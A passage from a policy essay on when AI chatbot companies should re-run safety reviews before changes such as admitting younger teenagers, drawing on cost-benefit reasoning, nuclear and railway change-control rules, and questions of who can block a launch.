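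All four inputs are partly guesses. There is some evidence for p when the change is a new age group. All 18 of the chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested failed a noticeable share of the criteria even when told the user was a teenager, so 50% may be too low. d is much harder to judge, since no study has compared test results with what later happened to real teenagers. C includes the cost of wrongly holding back a safe product, which the firm can only estimate.

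Setting H means putting a dollar value on harm to a child, and Srivastava refuses to convert non-financial harms into money so that they can be added to financial ones. The firm can avoid choosing a value by calculating the break-even point instead. If p is 50% and d is 80%, a $300,000 review is worth doing, compared with no testing, when avoiding the harm is worth more than $750,000. Managers who decline the review would then have to defend the view that avoiding the harm is worth less than that.

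The rule is also easy to manipulate. If a product manager enters 5% instead of 50% for p, the expected benefit of the full review falls from $2 million to $200,000, and the review no longer appears worthwhile. A firm should therefore use the rule to choose its triggers in advance and to set priorities among doubtful cases, but should not let anyone use it to cancel a review when the minimum age falls.

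### Objections to mandatory re-evaluation

Companies can fairly complain about delay. Torney says a full assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute can take weeks, by which time the product may have changed. The review described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* took about four person-months for a single safety case. A firm that updates its chatbot every week can't repeat this work for every update.

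An industry can screen every change without fully reviewing each one if most changes need only a recorded reason. *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016), from the Office of the Inspector General at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the NRC's estimates for nuclear reactors. Each reactor's owner screens about 475 changes a year, and about five need a fuller evaluation. Under the 10 CFR 50.59 criteria alone, a site applies for a licence amendment about once in ten years. These low numbers don't prove that the screening is right, because lenient screeners would also produce them.

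Delay can also keep something useful from teenagers. Some use chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations, and a lonely 15-year-old may have nobody else to talk to that evening. Those lost benefits belong in C. The firm can reduce them by first releasing the functions with the strongest evidence, such as homework help. But it can't do much about teenagers who give up waiting and go to a competitor that tested nothing, which is an argument for applying the same triggers to every company.

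Common Sense Media concluded in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots. On that view, no test result would justify lowering the age limit. There is still a reason to evaluate whether the chatbots are safe for minors, because it also found that minors could easily get around the age limits.

Alarm fatigue is a more practical worry. In the earlier monthly age sample, a 5% rate of false alarms means one every 20 months on average. A firm that watches 20 such measures will get about one a month, and people will learn to dismiss them. *ARC-2* proposes setting a combined alarm by its average run length, the number of checks normally made before it goes off, but says the thresholds still need calibration for each kind of system and setting. Until a firm has calibrated them, it should probably track only a few measures that it would act on, and repeat a surprising reading before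 it starts a review.

Companies can also game fixed thresholds. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that a company can raise its benchmark score without removing the underlying harm, for instance by training its model on the test questions. A product team could also split one large change into several that each stay below the threshold. Comparing every version with the last one fully reviewed, as the FDA advises for medical devices, counts those smaller changes together. Hidden test cases, replaced regularly, make training on the questions harder, but outsiders can't check them. Mock and colleagues accept some of this limitation by publishing their criteria and prompts but withholding full cases, some of which involve requests for suicide methods.

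### Who classifies a change and who can stop a launch

The product team should propose the response to a change because it knows the most about the change and is usually the first to hear of it, but it should not make the final decision. One former Meta employee told NPR that the company's faster, team-led reviews seemed almost "self-defeating" because outsiders scrutinize each new product and regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously.

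Under the European Commission's railway regulation, the company that proposes a change judges its significance by six criteria: the worst credible outcome, novelty, complexity, how well the company can monitor the change, whether it can reverse the change, and the sum of recent smaller changes. If the change is significant, an independent and competent body, which may be part of the company, assesses how the company has managed the risk. By these criteria, a lower age limit would be significant because the worst credible outcome is a child's death and the firm has never served children.

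Letting owners classify their own changes went badly at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California. Its owner, Southern California Edison, replaced the plant's steam generators from 2009 without a licence amendment, relying on the same rule that lets owners make lesser changes. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that one generator leaked in 2012 and that both units showed premature wear. The NRC later blamed the wear on vibration caused by the modified design, and the plant never returned to service.

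NRC inspectors had looked at the change in 2009 and accepted that it needed no amendment. The regulator's inspector general re-examined that judgement in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) and found "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right, as quoted in The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. Nobody can say whether a full review would have found the fault, but the case shows that having a second reader check such a decision may not be enough.

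Vague wording was probably part of the difficulty. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported in 2016 that staff found the guidance hard to use and that it did not clearly define a "more than minimal" increase in risk. One inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to understand it. A chatbot firm can avoid much of this by basing its main triggers on changes that are easy to verify, such as a lower minimum age, so that staff don't have to agree on whether a change is "significant".

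Whoever reviews the evidence must also be able to stop the launch. If the firm would admit 13-year-olds whatever the tests found, H in the cost rule is zero and the tests provide no protection. Srivastava requires the person who approves a high-consequence system to be neither its business owner nor the owner of the evaluation. The chatbot firm could give this role to a safety executive whose pay doesn't depend on user growth, and lock the age setting until that person signs.

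The chief executive could still dismiss or overrule the safety executive, as Meta's leaders reportedly overruled their safety staff. The firm could require the chief executive to put any such decision in writing, with reasons, and send it to the board. That would make these decisions more awkward, but only an outside body with legal power could prevent them.

Independent evaluators can supply evidence and publicity, but they can't block a release and they depend on funders. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the Institute's funders. The Institute still gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst rating, which suggests that such funding doesn't necessarily lead to a favourable result. A firm that hires its own evaluator should still agree, before testing starts, that the evaluator may publish a failure.
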